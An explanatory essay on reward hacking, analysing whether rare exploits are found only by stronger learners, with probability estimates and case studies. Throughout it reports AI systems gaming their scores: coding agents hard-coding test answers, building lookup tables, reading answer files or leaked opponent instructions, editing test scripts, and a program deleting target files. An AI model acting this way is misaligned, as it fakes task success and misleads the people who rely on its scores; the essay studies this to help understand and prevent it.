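# Rare reward exploits and the amount of search needed to find them

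## The argument in four steps

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high score without doing the task its designers wanted the score to measure. It happens because designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train the system on something they can measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised the people training them, and in many of these the surprise was a loophole in the score.

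One argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is that some loopholes in how a task is scored are so unusual that a weak system will hardly ever find one. It does the task properly because that is the only way it has found to get a good score. A stronger system tries more things, or cleverer things, and eventually finds the loophole and keeps using it. If this is right, a developer who watches a weak system behave well learns very little about the system that will replace it.

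### Basic terms and a running example

Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner wants every object back where it belongs. This is the true objective, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. If the robot is trained to reduce a count of visible clutter, that count is the proxy reward, the score that training computes and optimises. The robot can lower the count by putting the cups in the cupboard or by pushing them under a table. Putting them in the cupboard is an intended solution, which earns its score by doing the task as the designer meant. An exploit, such as hiding the cups under the table, earns a high score while failing the task.

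A policy is the rule a learner uses to choose its behaviour, and is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes higher-reward behaviour more likely. A robot might gain points for getting a mug into the sink and lose points for breaking it. Much of the argument about rare exploits depends on the fact that the algorithm can't strengthen behaviour the policy never produces, because that behaviour never receives a reward.

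An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate in a population with a fitness function, copies the high scorers, makes random changes to the copies and repeats the cycle. The fitness function is a proxy reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the process to horse breeding, where the breeder mates the fastest animals in the hope of faster foals. GenProg, one of the systems the paper describes, uses an evolutionary algorithm to repair faulty software. The more tests a candidate program passes, the more offspring it is likely to have.

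Suppose a language model has to write a program that converts dates from whatever format people type them in to a standard form. Its score is the number of visible tests, out of 20, that the program passes, and each test pairs one typed date with the right answer. The best date-reading program the model can write passes 17. But the model could also write a program that is only a table of the 20 typed dates and their answers. That program passes all 20 tests but fails on any other date.

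Programmers call this hard-coding, and studies of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, commonly examine it. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives agents a folder with a problem, some test cases and the script that runs them, and holds back up to ten further cases. An agent can hard-code the answers, have its program read them from the test file, or edit the script. Held-back tests easily catch hard-coded answers, but they also catch honest mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore does not treat passing the visible tests and failing the held-back ones as proof of reward hacking by itself. Its monitor checks the code for values copied from the visible tests, or for constant answers that could never work in general.

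Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a larger version of the date table. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that check one feature at a time and held-out tests that combine the features. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent ranked candidates by visible score, so it picked the table.

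### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Existence: some exploit scores higher than the best intended solution the learner can produce.
2. Rarity: a weak learner seldom or never tries that exploit.
3. Discovery: a strong searcher almost surely tries it.
4. Dominance: once the exploit has earned its reward, it displaces the intended solution.

Conclusion: good behaviour in weak learners does not predict good behaviour in strong ones.

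A proxy can be flawed without being hackable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies the opposite way from the true reward. This means there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards under the two scoring rules. This condition is easy to meet. They proved that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards fails to meet it only when one of the two is constant.

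Their cleaning robot example shows that a proxy can be hackable without satisfying Existence. The true reward gives one point for each of three rooms cleaned, and the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2), so the proxy is hackable. But a robot that cleans all three rooms also gets the full proxy score, which no exploit can beat. In the date example, Existence holds because the model's best honest score is 17. If the model could write a program worth 20, the table would only tie with it, and Existence would fail.

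Rarity refers to an exploit's sampling probability, the chance that a given learner produces it in one attempt. Discovery also depends on the search budget, the number of attempts that the search generates and scores. A search has discovered an exploit when it has generated one and received a reward for it. An exploit becomes dominant at takeover, when at least half of a learner's attempts use it. Even a well-known loophole may not become dominant, because an exploit with a heavy penalty for failure is worthwhile only above a certain success rate.

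If all four premises were true, strong learners would reliably cheat. The conclusion is only that the record of weak learners is poor evidence about strong ones. A sceptic who thinks that strong learners find the exploit half the time should still accept most or all of that conclusion.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is a way to measure how small a target a searcher can hit. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed counting the outcomes that are at least as good, by the searcher's own preferences, as the one it reached. Optimisation power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the number of all possible outcomes divided by that count. A searcher that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits. By definition, then, an exploit that makes up a tiny fraction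 of the possible outcomes takes many bits to reach.

Edge instantiation is a hypothesis about what lies in that corner. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article on a website that explained ideas from alignment, proposes that for most scoring rules people might write down, the maximum lies at a "weird extreme". The reasoning goes back to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push all the unconstrained features to extreme values. If an AI is rewarded for the number of smiling faces in the world, the size of each face is unconstrained. Smaller faces leave room for more of them, so a powerful enough maximiser would fill space with molecular ones. Patches to the scoring rule tend to move the maximum to another extreme. For example, an AI told to fill a cauldron would flood the building, and if it were also told to move no more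 than 50 kilograms, it would build helpers to move the rest.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* contains the matching formula. Let U be the proxy and V the true objective. Among the policies the designer thought of, π₁ has the highest expected U, and it is a good policy. The AI searches a larger set, which contains a policy π₀ with E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] and E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]. This is nearly the Existence premise, but it is only a possibility until someone exhibits π₀, and the smiling faces are a thought experiment about a perfect maximiser. Real learners often stop well short of the maximum. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is well known for settling on suboptimal policies, but that sudden improvements are also hard to rule out.

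The step from weak to strong AI rests on the context change problem. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares testing an AI with drawing from a barrel. Draws from one barrel give a statistical guarantee about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different one. An AI rewarded for smiles may at first be able to produce them only by being useful, but later it can tickle people or give them heroin. The scoring rule has not changed, but the wider set of options includes a harmful policy that scores higher than the beneficial one. The article also discusses an AI that conceals its aims until it is powerful, but the four premises don't require concealment, since a learner that has never encountered the exploit has nothing to conceal.

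In the older Arbital account, the weak AI lacks the bad option altogether. In the four premises, the option is available but unlikely to be found, so a weak learner that makes enough attempts may eventually do what a strong one does quickly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which helped bring reward hacking to the attention of mainstream machine learning, leaves the mechanism open. It predicts that such cases will probably become more common as agents and their environments grow more complex.

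Two principles for predicting new abilities, discussed since 2023, put the argument in a form that suits modern language models. According to one, any behaviour that would lower a model's training loss (a measure of its error during training) is likely to appear in future models, even if present ones hardly show it. Applied to exploits, this principle combines the Discovery and Dominance steps, because it implies that an exploit is likely to appear if it would earn more reward. It seems sound as a rule of thumb, though training can stall, or some other improvement can lower the loss first.

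The companion principle is that simple methods give way to complicated ones as models grow and train on more and better data. The standard example is step-by-step written reasoning, which made the answers of small models worse and those of large models better. This gives a different reason for an exploit to appear late, since a weak learner may try an elaborate exploit, botch it and earn nothing. The obstacle is then ability, and rarity hardly matters. For the date program, the principle works against the argument, because the table is the simple method and reading dates is the complicated one, so growing ability should favour the intended solution.

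### Three meanings of "strong"

The discovery step refers to a strong searcher, which can be strong in at least three ways. It can make more attempts, such as asking the same model for 10,000 date programs instead of ten. It can have greater ability, so that each attempt is more likely to contain a working idea. Or it can have a better rule for learning from attempts, so that after finding a lookup table by luck, it soon uses one regularly. Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected early on that its measure leaves out the number of trials. The objection is fair, because a few million blind guesses will usually hit a one-in-a-million target too.

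The distinction matters because a better programmer is more likely to think of the table and better able to build it, but is also more likely to write a program that passes all 20 tests honestly. Taking more attempts from an unchanged model doesn't make either outcome more likely on any single attempt, although it does improve the best honest program found.

Zhao and colleagues have evidence that whether stronger systems hack more depends on what "stronger" means. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out results, though even the best models had some gap. Longer search did not reliably shrink the gap, and among the worst runs the gap often grew as the search went on. So "stronger systems hack more" was false there for ability and partly true for search. This evidence is limited, because most of the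 gap came from programs whose features worked individually but broke in combination. Deliberate exploits like the compiler table were rare, so the trend with ability may mostly be a trend in competence.

### How the premises come apart

Each premise can fail while the others hold, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next. Observing an exploit in a powerful system shows that the exploit exists and was found, but showing that it was rare for weaker systems requires looking for it in those systems too.

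Existence can fail because the test suite is good or because the learner is capable, like the model that scores an honest 20. Even a deliberately faulty proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues mention that Pan and colleagues (2022) built such proxies and got reward hacking in five of nine settings. Rarity can fail because cheating is often easier than doing the task. Lehman and colleagues remark that it is often simpler for evolution to exploit a loophole in the fitness function than to achieve the desired outcome. A model that cannot parse dates may still be able to copy out 20 answers, so a weak learner may cheat where a strong one doesn't.

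In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report experiments in which Discovery and Dominance both failed, in different runs. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63 per cent of problems, while the model in training could at first solve only about 17 per cent of the harder problems. But in a run against this judge, a model that the experimenters had not primed with such empty answers produced them 5 times in 76,800 attempts, and the exploit never took hold. When the experimenters planted the exploits beforehand, so that the model tried them often, the exploits spread only on hard problems. On easy problems, most honest attempts already earn the reward, so an empty answer that the judge accepts has little advantage over other attempts.

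## What makes an exploit rare

The Rarity premise is about how often a learner tries an exploit, so an exploit is rare only relative to a particular learner. Let p be the probability that the learner samples the exploit. An evolutionary algorithm that changes characters of a program at random would practically never produce the whole table of 20 dates in one attempt. A language model might write the same table once in a hundred attempts, because it has read many lookup tables and probably some complaints about programmers who hard-code test answers.

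Lyu and colleagues measured p for the empty answers in their experiment. Before any training, 19 of their small model's 174,760 answers, or about 1 in 9,200, fell into one of the 14 types they were looking for. They then fine-tuned the model, training it briefly on a chosen set of examples, some of which they had replaced with empty answers. When one type made up 4 per cent of the examples, the model went on to produce that type about 4 per cent of the time, although the network was the same size as before.

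Models from different developers can differ just as much. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text-based games with a simulated file system to browse, and planted exploits in it, such as a file containing the answer. In runs of three games, Grok 4.1 Fast opened the answer file 56 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 never did. The two models won similar shares of the games they played honestly, so ability explains little of this difference. Models also differ in which exploits they use. GLM-5.1 opened the answer file in only 10 per cent of runs, but it read a leaked copy of its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Grok.

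Earlier training can also make an exploit rarer. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that learned from videos of people playing before it started reinforcement learning. Because of a glitch in the game, if the agent clicked an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, it received the item without making it, and the reward function counted the item. An agent trained on the full range of videos learned to do this, but a version trained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players make a lot of basic tools, did not. The researchers guessed that this version had a stronger habit of making things properly.

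### How many attempts a discovery takes

If one attempt is the exploit with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So, assuming the scorer rewards the exploit whenever it turns up,

chance of at least one discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt finds an exploit with probability p, the chance of finding it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for the chance that a language model solves a problem at least once in n tries. When p is small, the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)ⁿ, is very close to e^(−pn). For a 95 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of failure has to fall to 0.05, which happens when pn is about 3, so the searcher needs about 3/p attempts.

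Suppose the probability p of finding the exploit on any one attempt is 1 in 10,000. Then 1,000 attempts give a 9.5 per cent chance of finding it, 10,000 give 63 per cent, and 30,000 give 95 per cent. A developer who tests the learner on 1,000 attempts will most likely see nothing wrong, but a company that trains the same learner on a few hundred thousand attempts will almost certainly produce the exploit.

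For small p, the chance of discovery depends only on the product pn, so raising p tenfold helps as much as raising the search budget n tenfold. This makes it easy to conflate a more able learner with one that searches longer, although greater ability can also lower p.

The formula also shows that a model can be almost certain to find an exploit during training and still not learn it. At a rate of 1 in 9,200, the unprimed model in Lyu and colleagues' experiments should have produced about eight empty answers in its training run, with a chance of about 1 in 4,000 of producing none. It produced five, but did not learn to produce them more often. For reinforcement learning, exposure is a more useful measure than the chance of discovery because it also accounts for how often the scorer accepts the exploit.

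### Rarity and difficulty

An exploit can be rare even if it is easy to carry out. A lone opening brace is easy to type, but a model trained to write out mathematics is unlikely to answer with one. How long it takes to find an exploit also depends on which steps toward it earn a reward.

Suppose an exploit takes five steps in order, and at each step the learner makes the right move one time in ten. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, the probability p of success on each attempt is (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and the learner needs about 100,000 attempts on average. Now suppose the exploit is just as complicated and the learner no more capable, but each correct step earns a reward and the learner keeps a step once it has found it. Each step then takes ten attempts on average, so the whole exploit takes about 50. For a 95 per cent chance of success, the learner needs about 300,000 attempts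 in the first case and about 90 in the second.

Other learners often try to cheat but seldom succeed. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that many of the attempts at reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 model failed. On one task involving programming-contest problems, the model often wrote code to read the answers from a location that didn't contain them. A failed attempt like this earns nothing, so it doesn't count towards p. A low p may mean that the learner seldom thinks of the exploit or that its attempts seldom succeed, and greater ability reliably helps only with the second.

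### Isolated peaks and slopes

Biologists and computer scientists often picture a search as a walk over a landscape, where each point is a candidate and its height is the candidate's score. An evolutionary algorithm does well where the ground slopes up towards a peak, because small improvements lead it there. If the ground is flat except for a single spike, the algorithm can find the spike only by chance.

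Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, deliberately built a case of this kind. Their simulated organisms had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and a gene for each connection determined whether it was present. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations was useful, and the others were all equally bad. Hinton and Nowlan compared the good network to a needle in a haystack. With p at one in a million, blind guessing would need about three million organisms for a 95 per cent chance of success.

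They then let some genes leave their connections open. An organism tried random settings for its open connections during its life and stopped if it found the good network. With ten genes set correctly and ten left open, each trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the formula gives the organism a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 trials. If one of the open genes is set correctly instead, the chance rises to 86 per cent. This creates a slope, because an organism with more correct genes does better as long as the rest are open. An organism with 19 correct genes and one fixed wrongly can never succeed.

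The population found the good network only when its organisms could learn, and it then needed far fewer than a million of them. The organisms did not pass on what they had learned, so learning changed only the shape of the landscape. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as partial credit, because learning gives value to a set of genes that would be useless on its own. Biologists still argue about the experiment. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) maintains that it showed only that evolution readily selects the ability to learn, not that learned behaviour becomes fixed in the genes. Even if that is right, learning still gave the landscape a slope leading to the good network.

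Hinton and Nowlan also noticed that a population can reach the spike and then lose it. If a perfect organism mates with a different one, their offspring usually inherit a useless mixture of genes. Without learning, a perfect organism would average fewer than one perfect offspring, so the solution would die out even if the population discovered it many times.

Whether an exploit has a slope depends on the scoring rule. The date table has one because each correct entry passes another test. Adding entries can also raise the honest program's score. If it reads 17 of the dates properly, looking up the other three brings its score to 20. Editing the script that runs the tests is closer to an isolated peak, since a half-finished edit will usually crash the script and score nothing.

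What counts as "rare" therefore depends on the scoring. When the score is all-or-nothing, p for the complete exploit is a good guide to how long the search will take. If the score gives partial credit, the relevant probability is that of the next small improvement, and an exploit that no learner would ever produce in one go may be reachable through a few dozen such improvements.

### Narrow and broad exploits

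The argument about rare exploits is about narrow ones, which work only if the learner does something quite precise, such as triggering a particular bug. A broad exploit covers a wide range of behaviour, and a learner can reach it by steadily improving its score.

Dharna and colleagues give several examples of narrow exploits. In one, the hiders in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall. At a slightly different angle, the ramp would not have gone through.

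NetHack is a text-based game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Their agent scored an unprecedented 40 per cent without leaving the first level. It looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the character hallucinate. While the character hallucinates, the monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The reward function counted this as success because it checked only what was on the screen.

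Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this trick, so it is one of the better examples of what the argument predicts. The researchers suspected that their agent explored more deeply because a language model's judgements of progress had shaped its rewards. This is plausible, but it is speculation. If they are right, the agent succeeded partly because intermediate rewards led it toward the trick. To show that the trick was rare for the earlier algorithms, someone would need to count how often those agents ate a yellow mold.

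The most famous reward hack is a broad one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

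The agent didn't need a million-to-one accident to learn to circle, because a boat gains some reward by turning back for one target that has reappeared, and more by timing its turn to hit two. DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a problem with reward shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards on the way to a goal. Such rewards leave the best policy unchanged if each one equals the change in some measure of progress, because the rewards around a full circle then add up to zero (ignoring any discount for delay). Targets that keep reappearing give a reward on every lap. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in other places or there had been no lagoon. So even a broad exploit can depend on details of the environment.

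NetHack has a broad exploit as well. To win, a player must bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. Agents manage this so rarely that researchers usually train them on the game's score, which gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many agents stayed on the early levels and killed weak monsters for points, which is called camping.

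Human contestants were responsible for at least part of the reward hacking in the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge, although Dharna and colleagues present camping as something the agents learned. The organisers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), describes entries that deliberately restricted their agents to the top levels, which protected weak characters from dangerous monsters. The three best entries were programs with hand-written rules. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then went down quickly, which seems more like preparation than camping.

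Camping also mainly helps weak players. The winning program had a median score of 5,300, while human players who win the game average about 7 million. An agent that dies as soon as it goes deeper scores more by camping than by any honest play it can manage, so the Existence premise holds. The premise fails for a player who can win, because honest play scores far more, and an agent that got much better at NetHack would therefore have good reason to stop camping.

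The organisers thought a future competition should measure progress differently, and researchers have since started to do so. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports a second measure alongside the score, based on a human player's chance of winning after getting that far.

Neither CoastRunners nor camping supports the argument about rare exploits. The CoastRunners agent was weak by current standards and, as METR point out, had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were. If a weak learner can find an exploit through ordinary improvement, a developer can see this and fix the score before training anything stronger.

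### When attempts are not independent

The discovery formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of using the exploit and that no attempt affects another. Repeated attempts by one model often violate both assumptions. The same tendencies shape every attempt, and they may make an exploit very likely on one task and almost impossible on another.

In METR's tests, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs across HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. If every run had a 0.7 per cent chance of cheating, a tester would need about 430 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, but on that RE-Bench task a single run was enough. METR suggest that the model cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also have been harder.

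The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, o3 cheated in 10 out of 10 runs of a RE-Bench task. Clearer instructions did not help, but adding an instruction about the situation reduced this to 3 out of 10. The second figure is rough because there were so few runs, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

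An average exploit rate can mislead. If a model uses an exploit in 2 per cent of attempts on prompt A and in one attempt in a million on prompt B, the average across the two is 1 per cent. The table gives the chance of finding the exploit at least once if all the attempts go to the same prompt.

| Attempts | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt chosen by coin toss | Formula with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
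| 10 | 18.3% | 0.001% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.03% | 49.9% | 95.1% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 0.3% | 50.1% | almost 100% |

Using the average p causes little error with ten attempts, but with 300 it predicts a discovery 95 times in 100, when the true figure is about 50. Further attempts barely raise the true figure, because the exploit on prompt A has already been found and finding the one on prompt B would take about three million attempts. For a prompt chosen at random, the average p always overstates the chance of discovery when the prompts differ in p and there is more than one attempt.

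The average is much better for estimating whether the exploit will turn up on any of the prompts. If the tester splits the 300 attempts evenly between the prompts, the true chance of finding it at least once is 95.2 per cent, almost exactly what the formula gives. A developer can therefore use the average to estimate whether training will run into an exploit anywhere, as long as the attempts cover all the prompts, but not to judge whether a particular task is safe.

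Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in language models' attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and in attempts to get models to answer 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the whole set, that chance fell much more slowly for most models, because a few problems or requests had a tiny p and kept failing long after the others had succeeded. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average chance of failing k times in a row would be 1/(k + 1), which is still 1 per cent after 99 attempts. For a single problem with p = 0.5, the chance of 99 failures in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception because it answered every harmful request within the number of attempts allowed, so no requests with a tiny p slowed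 the fall in its average.

Attempts can also affect each other directly, if the model remembers them. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a full memory of the earlier games and an answer file hidden in the file system. The models often needed several games to find the file, and after using it once they almost always used it again. Suppose that a model finds the file in only one of 20 such runs, in the third game, and uses it in that game and every later one. At a rate of one run in 20, a 95 per cent chance of another discovery would take about 60 new runs. Taking the games as independent would give a much lower estimate, because the model cheated in 8 games out of 200, or 4 per cent, and at that rate about 75 games, or eight runs, would be enough.

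It is safer to estimate p separately for each prompt and to count fresh runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses per-prompt estimates in a simulator that predicts when reward hacking will take over a training run. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and updates them as simulated training continues. In the real training runs studied in the paper, the average hacking rate at the start did not determine when hacking would take over. Some models that hacked more often at first took much longer to reach that point.

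## What evolutionary algorithms found

Evolutionary algorithms are a useful test of the argument because their strength comes almost entirely from the number of attempts. They change candidates at random, and the candidates are usually too simple to model how they are scored. A small neural network, for example, can't represent the possibility that a physics simulator has a bug. If this kind of search finds an exploit, making and scoring many attempts was enough to find it.

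Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play Atari games with one of the simplest evolutionary algorithms. Each round starts from one network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. The algorithm makes 798 copies, adds random noise to the numbers in each, and has each copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the original network towards the best 50, giving more weight to those ranked higher. A run of 1,000 rounds plays about 800,000 games, and a run could last thousands of rounds.

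Evolutionary algorithms vary candidates at random, but each round builds on what scored well in the last, so 800,000 games are very different from 800,000 independent guesses, especially when partial progress toward the exploit also raises the score.

Many of the best-known cases come from 32 stories that Lehman and colleagues collected from researchers in the field. Few of these stories show that an exploit was rare or took a long search to find, and more often they show only that someone chose a bad scoring rule.

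### Bugs in simulators and opponents

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. But the simulator could not store numbers above a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero. An enormous braking force could therefore count as no force, which earned a perfect score.

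Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. This counts against Rarity, because an exploit can surprise the designer without being hard to find. Randomly generated software probably brakes much too hard quite often, in which case the population would have run into the bug early.

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures to swim when he came across a bug that probably gave more reward the more a creature exploited it. His simulator used the Euler method, which calculates the forces at one moment and treats them as constant until the next. The error is tiny for slow movements but builds up for fast ones. For a body part that swings like a weight on a spring, the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at each step, where ω measures how fast the part swings and Δt is the length of the step. Doubling the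 speed of the swing therefore quadruples the proportion of energy the method adds per step.

Some of Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. If twitching slightly faster always increased the reward slightly, the population could have evolved this behavior through small improvements, even though no random creature would have done it well. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many creatures Sims tested, so we can't tell from their account how long the search took.

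Sims's jumping creatures found something closer to an isolated peak. An error in the collision code threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. But a thrashing creature hits itself fairly often, so even this bug may not have been rare.

The way a learner represents its options can also make an exploit common. Students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

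The network could do this because it used an exponential function to choose coordinates. Raising an internal value from 2.3 to 9.2 moves the chosen square from about 10 squares away to about 10,000. A network that could only pick squares near the existing pieces could not have found the exploit, however long it searched.

### Loopholes that were easier than the task

Sims also had trouble evolving creatures that walked. He scored each creature on its average speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of growing useful limbs, and some turned somersaults to travel further. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

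Falling over is a broad loophole, since a slightly taller creature lands slightly further away. This example doesn't support the idea that weak searchers behave well, because falling takes only height, while walking takes coordinated movement of several limbs. A weak search should therefore find the exploit first, and a stronger one might get as far as walking.

The same pattern appeared when MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested GenProg, a program-repair tool, on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. Many different changes could stop a program from returning any numbers, while a real repair has to fix a particular fault. A test that checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled out this exploit.

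In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched target answers in a set of text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, though they were still plainly broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks when they were missing.

The file deletion is a better candidate for a rare exploit, because it took several generations and the perfect scores appeared all at once. It also shows that the assumption of independent attempts can fail badly, because the program that deleted the files earned a perfect score for its peers as well. That program therefore had no selective advantage over them, and the exploit only had to happen once and did not need to spread through the population.

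Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and theirs is one of the few stories that compare how common two kinds of solution are. They wanted to know whether evolution would arrive at a well-known design that steers with slight turns to either side. Many robots spun their way to the light instead. Watson and Ficici worked out that a very large share of possible robots spin, while only a tiny share have the delicate balance that the well-known design needs. Spinning wasn't an exploit, because the robots did reach the light, and it coped better with differences between robots. An unexpected solution can therefore be the more common one, so we can't assume that a solution is rare because it is surprising.

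### A scoring bug in Q\*bert

Q\*bert is an arcade game in which a creature hops between platforms. One of the networks trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, but the game did not advance to the second level. The previous record was around 24,000. The researchers couldn't explain the bug. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers hadn't known about it, although they had worked on a different version.

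Unlike most of the stories, this one includes figures. In the main experiment, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q\*bert and tested each in 30 games. The average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. Only the first is high enough to include points from the bug, so one run in three seems to have found it. With so few runs, the true rate of finding it could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

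The network that found the bug couldn't trigger it reliably. It scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, so the exploit worked in the other eight (27 per cent). Eight scores just under a million would account for almost all of the 263,242 average. The network was identical in every game, but the games began with up to 30 idle moves, and the difference in starting position was apparently enough to make the exploit fail.

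The researchers had also saved the three networks after about a fifth of the training time. None of them averaged more than 8,000 points then, so the bug probably became part of the network's play later. This is some evidence for Discovery, because the same algorithm found the exploit after making more attempts. But three runs of a rival evolution strategy also had the full training time, and the best averaged only 12,775.

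The exploit probably had to turn up repeatedly before the network learned it. Because the algorithm uses only the ranking, a copy that scores a million has no more influence than one that narrowly comes first. By the formula for the weights, the top copy contributes about 8 per cent of the next step and the other 49 contribute the rest, so a single lucky copy could easily have had little effect. At the end of training, the exploit still occurred in only 27 per cent of games, well short of the half needed for takeover, although it supplied nearly all of the network's points.

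Another Q\*bert network learned to jump off the edge when an enemy was close behind, and the enemy followed it and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the kill earned enough points to regain the lost life, so the network could repeat the trick over and over. Lehman and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, instead attribute it to a known bug that kept the game from counting the lost life. Either way, each repetition earned more points, so scores could rise gradually as networks used the trick more often, which seems not to have been the case with the blinking platforms.

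Of these cases, the blinking platforms come closest to the argument's prediction. Most runs missed this obscure exploit, which appeared late and scored far more than ordinary play. But the same algorithm did badly on other games with the same number of attempts per round. In Seaquest, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. A search can evaluate a huge number of candidates and still explore only a small part of what is possible, so evaluating many candidates doesn't by itself make discovery almost certain.

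### After a loophole is closed

Closing one loophole often exposes another. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that could jump, and at first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally a creature evolved into a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well by growing a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first, and the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

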